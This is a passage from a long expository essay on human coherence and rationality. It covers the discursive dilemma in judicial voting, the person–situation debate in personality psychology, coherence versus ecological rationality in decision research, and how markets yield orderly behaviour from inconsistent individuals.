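The same simulation also provides some evidence that structure helps. When any problem could attach to any choice, 26% of the completed choices solved problems. The share was 37% when the more important problems had access to more choices, and 58% when each problem had access to only one. Under a moderate workload, the share rose from 4% in the loosest arrangement to 60% in the strictest. With the stricter arrangement, however, decisions usually took longer and problems spent more time waiting for a choice they could attach to.

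Researchers disagree about how reliable these figures are. Critics who reran the program found that its decision makers all moved together, although it was meant to model an anarchy. Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that the critics' proposals for saving the theory were contrary to its spirit, but that doesn't fix the program. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *The garbage can model of organizational choice*, rebuilt the model with separate agents and concluded that some of the original results might be artifacts, though its basic insights held under a wide range of conditions. The exact percentages are therefore less trustworthy than the general picture.

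### How consistent judges can make an inconsistent court

A group can contradict itself even when its goals are clear and every member is careful and consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant breached it (Q).

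| | Valid contract (P) | Breach (Q) | Liable (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row except the last is consistent. The court holds, by two votes to one on each question, that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This inconsistency, known as the discursive dilemma, arises because different pairs of judges form the majorities on validity and breach, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

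A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that two propositions with equal support get the same verdict.
- It always produces a group view that is complete, consistent and includes whatever follows from it.

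The three judges show why. P and Q each have two supporters, and so does "not both P and Q", which Judges 1 and 2 accept. A rule that treats members and propositions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If the court accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected "not both P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But P follows from "P and Q", and the court has rejected P.

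The court has to give up some requirement, and the *premise-based procedure* gives up equal treatment of propositions. The judges vote only on P and on Q, and the court accepts whatever follows. Here it finds a valid contract and a breach, so it holds the defendant liable. Only the procedure has changed, and the judges' opinions are the same. This makes it an unusually clean removal test, although it rests on logic rather than observation. The test concerns the coherence of the court, since the judges were already consistent.

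The premise-based procedure makes the court less responsive to its members. Two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable, but the court finds the defendant liable. In List and Pettit's starker second example, three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so the company makes the sacrifice under the premise-based procedure.

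The procedure also gives members a reason to misreport their views. Judge 1 believes there was a valid contract but thinks the defendant should not be held liable. Judge 1 can get that result by voting "no" on the contract, which creates a majority against it. People may also disagree about which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another person's conclusion, and whoever chooses the premises may determine the outcome of the case.

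The court could also guarantee consistency by letting one judge decide everything, but this would ignore the other two. Requiring more than two-thirds support for every proposition would prevent contradictions too, but the judges split two to one on every question in the table, so the court would reach no view at all. Discussion might bring the judges' opinions close enough for majority voting to work, but this isn't guaranteed.

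Groups face the same difficulty over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September they vote on whether to cut other spending. If the party has also ruled out borrowing, a "no" in September would contradict its earlier decisions, even if every member has a consistent budget in mind. The party can avoid this only by letting its recorded decisions limit the new vote, or by reopening one of them. List and Pettit later argued that a group that reliably keeps its decisions consistent can be an agent in its own right, with judgments that counting its members' opinions on each question would not reveal.

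## The person–situation debate and the part played by social roles, 1928 to the present

A judge who is patient all day in front of colleagues and the public may lose their temper every evening at home. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about coherence across situations, meaning how far people carry the same character from one setting to another. Some philosophers and psychologists suggest that people stay consistent partly because their roles and relationships stay the same.

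### Honesty tests in American schools

In the 1920s many American schools taught honesty as a trait, assuming that children who learned it in class would be honest elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, of Teachers College at Columbia University, tested that assumption. Fairchild (2006), a dissertation on the project, reports that 10,865 pupils took part in the honesty studies and that each was tested for about four hours.

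In one test, pupils took a vocabulary quiz and handed it in. The researchers secretly copied the answers, then returned the originals with an answer key and asked the pupils to mark their own work. Changed answers were evidence of cheating. In another test, each pupil received a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, apparently part of a different puzzle. The researchers had numbered the boxes by seat, so they could tell who kept the dime. Pupils also tried to solve puzzles with their eyes shut. The chance of solving one three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096.

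Hartshorne and May could then check whether pupils who cheated on one test also cheated on another. A correlation of 1 would mean that pupils' scores on the two tests matched perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that one score didn't help predict the other. The psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett later put the average correlation between different kinds of honesty test at 0.23, so a pupil who changed quiz answers might well not steal the dime.

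Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not a single trait. They thought a child's conduct depended on the situation, on what the child had learned in similar situations and on whether the child saw what the act implied. They remarked that many boys speak one way at Sunday school, another at dinner and a third in the alley.

They may have overstated their conclusion. A correlation of 0.23 is low but not zero, and when Roger Burton reanalyzed the data in 1963, he found evidence of a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest. A single test is also a crude measure, since a pupil might return the dime because they hadn't noticed it.

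### Mischel's challenge and Epstein's reply

In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel used such low correlations to challenge the whole study of personality. Mischel (2004) recalls an early example in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb studied how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14.

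Mischel argued in 1968 that personality measures seldom correlated above 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in behavior (0.3 squared), but the situation doesn't necessarily explain the other 91%. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that some of social psychology's most famous situational effects, including those in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, were equivalent to correlations of only about 0.4.

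Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that single acts are too unreliable to measure a trait, and that psychologists should average many of them. Suppose any two honest or dishonest acts correlate at 0.2. A simple explanation is that a fifth of the variation in each act comes from stable differences between people, and the rest from the particular occasion, such as a headache or a hard question. Averaging ten acts leaves the stable part at 0.2 but shrinks the rest from 0.8 to 0.08, because the accidents of different occasions partly cancel out. Stable differences now make up 0.2 out of 0.28, so this average should correlate at about 0.71 with the average of another ten acts.

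The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between single acts, *k* is the number of acts in each average and R is the correlation between two averages. The same reasoning also gives the correlation between an average and one further act. With *r* = 0.2, the results are:

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another such average | Correlation with one further act |
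|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) found this pattern in daily life, using reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions. Single responses were rarely consistent, but averages were highly stable. Epstein's reply therefore supports the idea that some people are more honest or sociable than others on the whole.

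Averaging a person's behavior over many acts doesn't make single acts predictable. If the correlation between single honest acts is 0.2, then even endless records of clerks' past honesty could not correlate with what they do next Friday at more than about 0.45, the square root of 0.2.

Averaging also can't show where the stability comes from. If a pupil takes all ten tests under the same strict teacher, the teacher's influence affects every result and doesn't average out. The pupil might act honestly all ten times because they are honest or because the teacher is watching. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat the tests with a different teacher.

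### Regular patterns of inconsistency

Some of the variation that averaging removes is regular. Mischel imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive toward people with less power and friendly toward people with more, while the other does the reverse. If both keep this up for years, each is predictable, but their average scores don't distinguish them.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, report evidence of such "if-then" profiles from another summer camp, this one for children with behavior problems. The children studied were 7 to 13 years old. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child reacted to teasing or a friendly approach from another child, and to praise, a warning or a time-out from an adult.

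The researchers scored each child against the average for each situation, which removed differences common to most children, such as being angrier when teased than when praised. They then divided each child's records into two sets and compared the resulting profiles. The two profiles correlated on average at 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk, whereas they should have been unrelated if the ups and downs were only noise. One child, whose two profiles correlated at 0.89, was much more verbally aggressive than others after a warning from an adult, but less so when another child approached in a friendly way.

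The average profile was thus moderately stable for aggression and compliance but only weakly stable for friendly talk. All the records came from one camp in one summer, so the study can't show whether a child's profile would stay the same after a move to a new school.

Profiles may also explain why people feel more consistent than Newcomb's figure suggests. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed observations of 63 college students. Those who considered themselves consistently conscientious had much more stable if-then profiles over the semester than the others, though they were no more consistent across situations.

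William Fleeson showed in 2001 how much a person's behavior can vary around a steady average. Students carried handheld computers for two or three weeks and rated their behavior several times a day. The typical student acted in very introverted and very extraverted ways, and most ways in between, but had much the same average from one week to the next. Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher later combined 15 studies of this kind and found that people's scores on personality questionnaires correlated with their average behavior at 0.42 to 0.56, well above Mischel's 0.3 for single situations.

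If people respond to each kind of situation in their own regular way, someone who keeps the same job, spouse and friends will look consistent, because the same few situations keep coming up. A new role could alter that person's behavior even if nothing inside them had changed.

### Do steady roles keep people steady?

Philosophers joined the debate late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* notes that by the 1980s many psychologists had given up the extreme view that situations matter and character doesn't. But in the late 1990s Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the same evidence against Aristotle's account of virtue, in which a virtuous person has a firm character that leads them to act well in very different circumstances. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) argues that Aristotelian ethics relies on a doubtful psychology.

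Critics of this view cite a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 trainee ministers past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late.

The philosopher Maria Merritt draws heavily on Doris, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Virtue Ethics, Exemplars, and Social Psychology*. Merritt accepted that good conduct probably depends on social settings but denied that this rules out virtue. Suppose a nurse has been kind for 30 years, partly because colleagues expect it and patients are grateful. Aristotle's ideal requires the nurse to be kind even without that support. David Hume's account requires only that a virtue be useful or agreeable to the nurse or to other people, and kindness that depends on a good ward can be both. But the nurse might become callous after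 moving to a ward where callousness is normal.

Darley and Batson's experiment is poor evidence for this kind of dependence, because being late is a temporary circumstance, not a role. Starting a job or getting married comes closer to a removal test because it adds a lasting role, but other things always change at the same time.

Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, compare four reviews of how personality changes after life events. In at least three of the reviews, people became more conscientious and less neurotic after starting work. No effect of marriage appeared in more than two. The most recent review, which covered 196,256 people in seven long-running surveys, found only small effects of any event. *Personality Development in Emerging Adulthood* found that neither leaving home nor finishing school affected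 how young adults' main traits changed.

Even the result for work is uncertain, because some of the rise in conscientiousness may come from growing up, as with the German recruits. In one of the reviews, two-thirds of the studies had no comparison group who hadn't experienced the event, and every sample relied on self-reports. Oeltjen and Kandler followed 623 people for four years and also had people who knew them rate them. The effects varied with age, gender, how people felt about the event and who did the rating.

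The timing of this maturation is better evidence for the influence of roles. People tend to mature earlier in cultures where they usually take on adult roles earlier.

If a job does make people more conscientious, it might do so by forming habits, as Oeltjen and Kandler describe. Employers reward punctuality, employees repeat it, and it becomes a habit that spreads to the rest of life. Or the job might support conscientiousness only while people are employed, in which case they should become less conscientious when they retire. No effect of retirement appeared in three or more of the reviews, which is slight evidence against the second explanation, though small effects are easy to miss.

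These studies also mostly measure how much of a trait people have on average, so they can miss differences between roles. A more conscientious employee may still be careless at home. In 1997, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared roles more directly by asking students to rate their own traits in five different roles. On average, the students saw themselves as most conscientious as employees and most extraverted as friends. These were self-descriptions too, but they fit the idea that a role brings out a particular kind of conduct while a person is in it.

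### What stays the same when roles change

Genetic studies suggest that personality does not depend entirely on social roles. Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko combined twin, family and adoption studies in 2015 and estimated that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in personality. In a Minnesota study published in 1990, the personality scores of identical twins who grew up apart correlated at about 0.5, much the same as those of identical twins who grew up together.

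These results make it hard to believe that people's overall traits come mainly from the family and social settings they grow up in. But genes may affect traits partly by leading people into certain roles. A sociable twin may go into sales, where customers reward sociability every day, and the other twin may do the same in another city. Heritability also concerns differences between people, so it doesn't show that any one person behaves the same at work and at home.

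Another test is whether people keep their place relative to others as they age. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies that had measured the same people more than once. Scores taken about seven years apart correlated at 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 around age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. A larger meta-analysis by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues in 2022 found that stability rises early in life but levels off in young adulthood.

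Defenders of roles can explain this rise by the tendency of people to settle into lasting jobs and relationships as they grow up, but it also fits the view that personality matures from within. Testing these explanations would require comparing the same people before and after their roles changed. The longest studies span many such changes, but their results conflict. Rodica Damian and colleagues reported in 2019 that Americans kept some of their standing on personality traits between the ages of 16 and 66. Mathew Harris and colleagues found no significant stability in 174 Scots between the ages of 14 and 77. But teachers had rated the Scots as children, while the Scots rated themselves in old age, and this change of rater would weaken the correlation between the ratings even if nobody had changed.

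The strong claim that most coherence depends on scaffolds therefore looks doubtful for people's average traits, but it is more plausible for how they behave in a particular setting, where traits alone predict little.

### Cultures that expect less sameness

Not everyone thinks people ought to be the same in every role. Eunkook Suh found in 2002 that South Koreans described themselves as more changeable across situations than North Americans did, and that their happiness was less closely tied to consistency. Americans also judged consistent people more favorably, but this preference was much weaker among South Koreans.

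The difference does not simply follow the divide between individualist and collectivist cultures. Timothy Church and colleagues studied six countries in 2008 and found some consistency across roles in all of them. Japanese participants were less consistent than Americans and Australians, as expected, but participants in Mexico, Malaysia and the Philippines, which researchers usually also class as collectivist, did not show the same general pattern.

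A person can be coherent over time without being coherent across situations, like a son who is quiet with his parents and loud with his friends week after week. Tammy English and Serena Chen reported in 2007 that Asian Americans' descriptions of themselves varied more between relationships than European Americans' did, but were just as stable over time within each relationship.

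## Whether coherence is the right standard, from the 1970s dispute over biases to ecological rationality

Cultures differ over how consistent a person should be across roles. Many economists and psychologists have held choices and beliefs to a stricter standard, treating inconsistency in them as irrational in anyone. Others reply that such inconsistency is often harmless and sometimes sensible. If so, a ledger or an office that makes people consistent may not be correcting a fault.

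### How consistency became the standard

Coherence norms judge decisions by their consistency with one another. One norm forbids circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Others come from the laws of probability. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain must also think there is a 30% chance of no rain, though the 70% estimate may still be wrong.

Coherence norms are attractive partly because people can apply them when nobody knows the right answer. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) point out that a tape measure can settle a disagreement about distance, but nothing similar can settle the probability that a witness is lying. People with different information can reasonably give different probabilities. An observer can still check whether one person's probabilities are consistent with each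 other, so coherence became what Tversky and Kahneman call "the touchstone of human rationality".

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a leading critic of this standard, thinks the Cold War also helped establish it. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) describes strategists who hoped that formal rules of choice would protect the world from its leaders' tempers. Leonard Savage, who worked out one of the main systems of such rules in 1954, thought his rules applied only in "small worlds" such as roulette, where a person knows every possible outcome. He called it ridiculous to use them where something unforeseen might happen, but many later economists ignored this limit.

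At first, psychologists thought people met the standard fairly well. A 1967 review of 110 studies concluded that the laws of statistics were a good first approximation to how people make inferences. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman accepted the coherence norms but argued that people fall short of them because they rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, which often work but also cause systematic errors.

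### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Suppose a gambler can choose between two bets, each worth 7 chips on average. The small-stakes bet offers a 10 in 12 chance of winning 9 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of losing 3. The large-stakes bet offers a 3 in 12 chance of winning 91 chips and a 9 in 12 chance of losing 21. A gambler who prefers the small-stakes bet should also put a higher price on it.

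Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. For *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of six imaginary pairs. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the small-stakes bet, 73% of the students put a higher price on the large-stakes one. Only 17% ever made the opposite reversal, choosing the large-stakes bet but pricing it lower.

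Students might have been careless with imaginary money, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports 53 complete games by 44 players. The players, who included a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot and seven casino dealers, used their own money at 5 to 25 cents a chip. Each player chose one bet from each of 10 favorable and 10 unfavorable pairs, then priced all 40 bets one at a time.

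The pricing rule gave players a reason to state what a bet was really worth to them. After the player named a price, a spin of the roulette wheel determined the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the dealer bought the bet at the offer. Otherwise, the player had to play it. A player who valued a bet at 7 chips but asked for 12 would miss an offer of 10 and have to play the bet instead.

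| Bets | Player chose | Player put a higher price on the other bet |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | Small stakes | 185 of 229 times (81%) |
| Favorable | Large stakes | 25 of 255 times (10%) |
| Unfavorable | Large stakes | 85 of 112 times (76%) |
| Unfavorable | Small stakes | 46 of 236 times (20%) |

Random slips would have produced about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a favorable bet start from the amount they could win, here 91 chips, and reduce it too little to allow for the poor odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. When pricing unfavorable bets, people start from the amount they could lose, so they pay too much to avoid the large-stakes bet. The result for unfavorable bets is less certain, because the analysis left out about a third of the pairs, and most of the omitted pairs went against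 the prediction.

A reversal can make someone vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose a player prefers the small-stakes bet but values it at $3 and the large-stakes bet at $5, and will buy or sell at those prices. A dealer can sell the player the large-stakes bet for $5, take it back in exchange for the small-stakes bet, and then buy the small-stakes bet for $3. The player has lost $2 and has no bet. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had made reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing how a money pump would work. The other two refused to change anything.

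### Linda the bank teller

The most famous demonstration concerns beliefs. Two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. If 5 of 100 women are bank tellers, at most 5 are feminist bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 Canadian undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second answer, which must be wrong because adding feminism makes the description less likely to be true, even though it sounds more like Linda.

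Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To check this, Tversky and Kahneman had another group rate the probability of both statements, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the simpler statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% made the error. When students chose which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller.

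Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. In the version with ratings, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. But when the two statements appeared in a list of eight to be ranked, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it, compared with 89% of undergraduates with no training in statistics. Practicing physicians did no better with medical cases, where on average 91% ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more probable than the rare symptom alone.

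Gigerenzer objects that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and it is more plausible that Linda is a feminist bank teller. He reports that the error largely disappears when people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect with questions about men's health. When students estimated percentages, 65% gave a higher estimate for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students estimated numbers out of 100 men, 25% made this error, and 11% did when they also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

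Whatever the explanation, similar students made far fewer errors when given better questions, which is good evidence that something outside the mind can make beliefs more coherent. It is much weaker evidence of how incoherent people usually are, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results are a biased estimate of how common such errors are.

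### Judging a rule by its results

Herbert Simon, whose theory of organizations started from the limits of human reason, had already proposed another standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he set out in 1955 to describe rational behavior for creatures with limited information and ability to calculate. He later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of scissors, because neither alone explains behavior.

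Since the 1990s Gigerenzer has developed this idea into ecological rationality, which judges a decision method by how well it works in the environment where it is used. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig show how much this standard can differ from coherence. A person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that it does and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the numbers add up to more than 100%. But the second person is far more likely to accept effective treatment.

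Gigerenzer's best-known example of a rule that works is *take-the-best*. Suppose someone has to guess which of two towns has more people. They know three facts about each, listed here from most to least informative, with weights to show how much each fact matters.

| Clue | Weight | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-division football club | 4 | Yes | No |
| University | 2 | No | Yes |
| Main-line station | 1 | No | Yes |
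| Weighted total | | 4 | 3 |

Someone using take-the-best looks at the most informative clue first. Only Town A has a top football club, so they choose Town A and ignore the other clues. If both towns had a club, they would check for a university next. Adding up the weights gives the same answer, by 4 to 3. The two methods agree for any two towns that differ on at least one clue, because each weight is greater than the sum of the weights below it. In an environment like this, weighing every clue takes more work and never improves the guess.

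With weights of 4, 3 and 2, however, Town B would win by 5 to 4 and take-the-best would give the wrong answer. Even then, the rule might do better in practice, because people have to learn the weights from experience. Someone who has seen only ten towns may overestimate the importance of stations by chance, and using those weights would carry the mistake into later guesses. Arkes and colleagues cite an analysis of 51 environments in which 90% to 97% of comparisons met at least one condition under which simple rules of this kind match the weighted total.

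Take-the-best can't produce circular preferences with yes-or-no clues, but a similar rule that ignores small differences can. The job candidate of 1955 who had circular preferences could have been following one such rule in every choice, taking the higher rank unless the other contract paid over $500 more.

Good manners can also lead people to violate the coherence norm that adding an option should not reverse a person's preference between the others. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who won't take the last apple from a basket but would take one if there were two. Adding the second apple makes the guest prefer taking the first to taking nothing. Etiquette is a scaffold that here makes the guest's choices less consistent by that norm but easier for others to predict.

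Complete coherence may be unachievable in any case. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. These 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs, and checking one pair a second would take about 156 eight-hour days. Checking pairs would also miss contradictions that appear only when three or more beliefs are combined. For example, the court that found a valid contract and a breach but no liability contradicted itself, although any two of its three findings could be true together.

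### The search for actual losses

The usual defense of coherence norms is that people who break them will lose money or be harmed in some other way. Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of this. They found 107 articles that linked circular preferences to money pumps or similar schemes, but none showed a person being exploited repeatedly. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether people lost anything as a result. In those four, people who lost money through their reversals soon made fewer of them or lost less. In one, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds.

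Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one was worth a closer look.

One reason they give for why money pumps are rare is that people learn quickly once inconsistency starts to cost them money, though whether real markets teach them this is a separate question. Another is that incoherent beliefs may be no less accurate than coherent ones. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, mostly economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer, and found no correlation between the consistency and accuracy of their estimates. But the men's beliefs didn't explain who had taken the test, so the study can't show which kind of belief leads to better decisions. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested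 a simpler reason in 1971, that the world, unlike their experiments, isn't designed to exploit people's shortcuts.

The review shows that researchers rarely looked for losses, which doesn't prove that there are none, as Arkes and colleagues acknowledge. Gigerenzer's later summary is less careful because it describes the first group of articles as over 100 studies that reported circular preferences. Those articles were the results of a keyword search, and many may not have tested anyone's preferences.

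### Losses without a swindler

Incoherence can cost people money even when nobody exploits it. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it, perhaps because it contains a larger share of green. The shorter sequence has about a 12.5% chance of appearing and the longer one about 8.1%, so the mistake costs $1.10 on average. Arkes and colleagues accept that this comes close to demonstrating real losses, but point out that the students had no chance to learn from them.

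The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave a different reply in 2000, based on who breaks the norms. They argued that if a norm were wrong for a task, the people best able to understand the task would not be especially likely to follow it. They found that students with higher scores on college entrance tests were more likely to avoid the Linda error and several others, though not all. This is some evidence that the norms those students followed are appropriate, and that the students who broke them misunderstood something. But abler students may also be better at guessing which answer a psychologist wants, and a norm can be correct without being very useful in daily life.

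Data on households come closer to showing how much consistency benefits people. In a 2014 study, the economist Syngjoo Choi and colleagues used the consistency index to score the choices a large sample of Dutch adults made in an experiment. People with scores one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth. Consistent choices may have helped them save, but some other ability or habit could have produced both the consistency and the wealth.

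Financial markets are harder to interpret. Share prices vary with the weather, and an investor might lose money by trading on a good mood brought on by sunshine. Arkes and colleagues reply that such trading may be foolish without violating any coherence norm. *Axiomatic and ecological rationality* takes a middle position, that both standards are usable and each can inform the other. The evidence fits that view better than either extreme. It doesn't show that every inconsistency is harmful, but it gives no reason to assume that inconsistency is always harmless.

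### What institutions might be for

None of this affects whether scaffolds make people more coherent, but it does affect why societies have them. If incoherence does little harm, ledgers, offices and contracts probably developed for another reason, perhaps to help people coordinate and trust one another, with consistency as a by-product. Ben charges the same $50 for every market stall because the stallholders need to know what they will pay, whether or not his own preferences are coherent. If incoherence is harmful, some institutions may exist to correct it, just as the parent uses a ledger to avoid spending the boiler money on shoes.

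Institutions built for coordination should require consistency mainly where other people rely on it. The baker's contract, for example, secures the hotel's bread but leaves the baker free to want something different every day. Institutions built for correction should also protect people from their own confusion. Laws that let buyers cancel a purchase within a few days seem closer to this second kind, though they also protect buyers from pushy salespeople.

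Some rules could serve both purposes. Arkes and colleagues defend consistency in court because it helps the law treat defendants equally. In an experiment they describe, 27 judges and other legal professionals read rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. When the evidence was given as probabilities, 45% found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% when the same evidence was given as numbers of people. Two defendants could therefore receive different verdicts because their expert witnesses phrased the same facts differently. Requiring every expert to use numbers of people would remove that difference. It would also improve the judges' reasoning, since 68% correctly estimated the chance that the DNA was the defendant's when given numbers of people, compared with 13% when given probabilities.

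## Money, prices and markets as substitutes for individual rationality, 1950 to the present

A ledger, if it works, makes its owner more consistent. Several economists have argued that a market instead produces orderly aggregate behavior while the people in it stay as inconsistent as before. If so, orderly prices would not be evidence that buyers and sellers are coherent. Whether trading also makes traders more consistent is a separate question.

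### Travelers without maps and shoppers without tastes

The American economist Armen Alchian started from the fact that nobody running a business knows what would maximize its profits. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he assumes that people have no foresight, to see how much order remains. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might call them wise. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveler has changed route.

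Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and they only have to do better than their actual competitors. Selection therefore makes the behavior of firms coherent without requiring any manager to be coherent.

Even a long run of success may be due to luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss catches up. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Likewise, nobody can tell whether a firm has lasted a century through luck without knowing how many firms started.

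Gary Becker made a related argument about shoppers in 1962 that doesn't rely on selection. Suppose each of 1,000 shoppers has $12 to spend on rice at $2 a bag and beans at $1 a can. On a graph, the baskets that cost exactly $12 form a straight line, called the budget line, from 6 bags and no cans to 12 cans and no bags. The shoppers have no tastes, so each picks a point on the line at random. On average they spend half their money on rice and buy 3 bags. If rice goes up to $3, each can buy at most 4 bags, and the average falls to 2. The shoppers buy less rice when its price rises, as textbooks predict, even though none of them is trying to respond to the price.

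The general formula for the average amount bought is:

average amount = *a* × *I* / *p*

Here *a* is the average share of income that goes to the good, *I* is income and *p* is the price. Peck (2006) points out that one person with a stable, standard preference ranking would buy exactly this amount. The average shopper is therefore consistent even when the real shoppers are not. Suppose rice costs $2 a bag and beans $1 a can in the first week, the prices are swapped in the second, and each shopper spends $12 a week. A shopper choosing at random might buy 5 bags and 2 cans, then 2 bags and 5 cans. These purchases conflict, because in either week the other basket would have cost only $9. The average shopper buys 3 bags and 6 cans, then 6 bags and 3 cans. These purchases don't conflict, because in either week the other basket would have cost $15.

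Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns that Becker showed only that demand falls as prices rise. He did not show that markets are efficient, because shoppers who choose at random will often buy beans when they prefer rice.

Becker also took the prices as given. As Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, the economist Israel Kirzner objected that the argument therefore still assumed some rationality. If every shopper accepts the posted price, somebody else has to change it when the rice runs out. According to Econlib, Kirzner thought at least some people in a market must act purposefully for it to reach equilibrium.

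### Traders who name their prices at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much purpose traders need for a market to work by building traders that set their own prices but had almost no purpose. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes how the experiment grew out of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Twelve students traded an imaginary good, six as buyers and six as sellers. Each seller knew only their own costs, such as $34 for the first unit and $46 for the second, and each buyer knew only what the units were worth to them.

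The students traded in a double auction. Buyers could post bids and sellers could post asking prices at any time. Only the highest bid and the lowest asking price counted, and a trade took place when the two met. Supply equaled demand at a price between $82 and $86. The students didn't know this range, but their prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked their teachers to enter one too. Gode and Sunder's program had one line. A seller asked for a random amount between the unit's cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value. These "zero-intelligence" traders remembered and learned nothing. Their only restriction was that they could not propose a price at which they would lose money.

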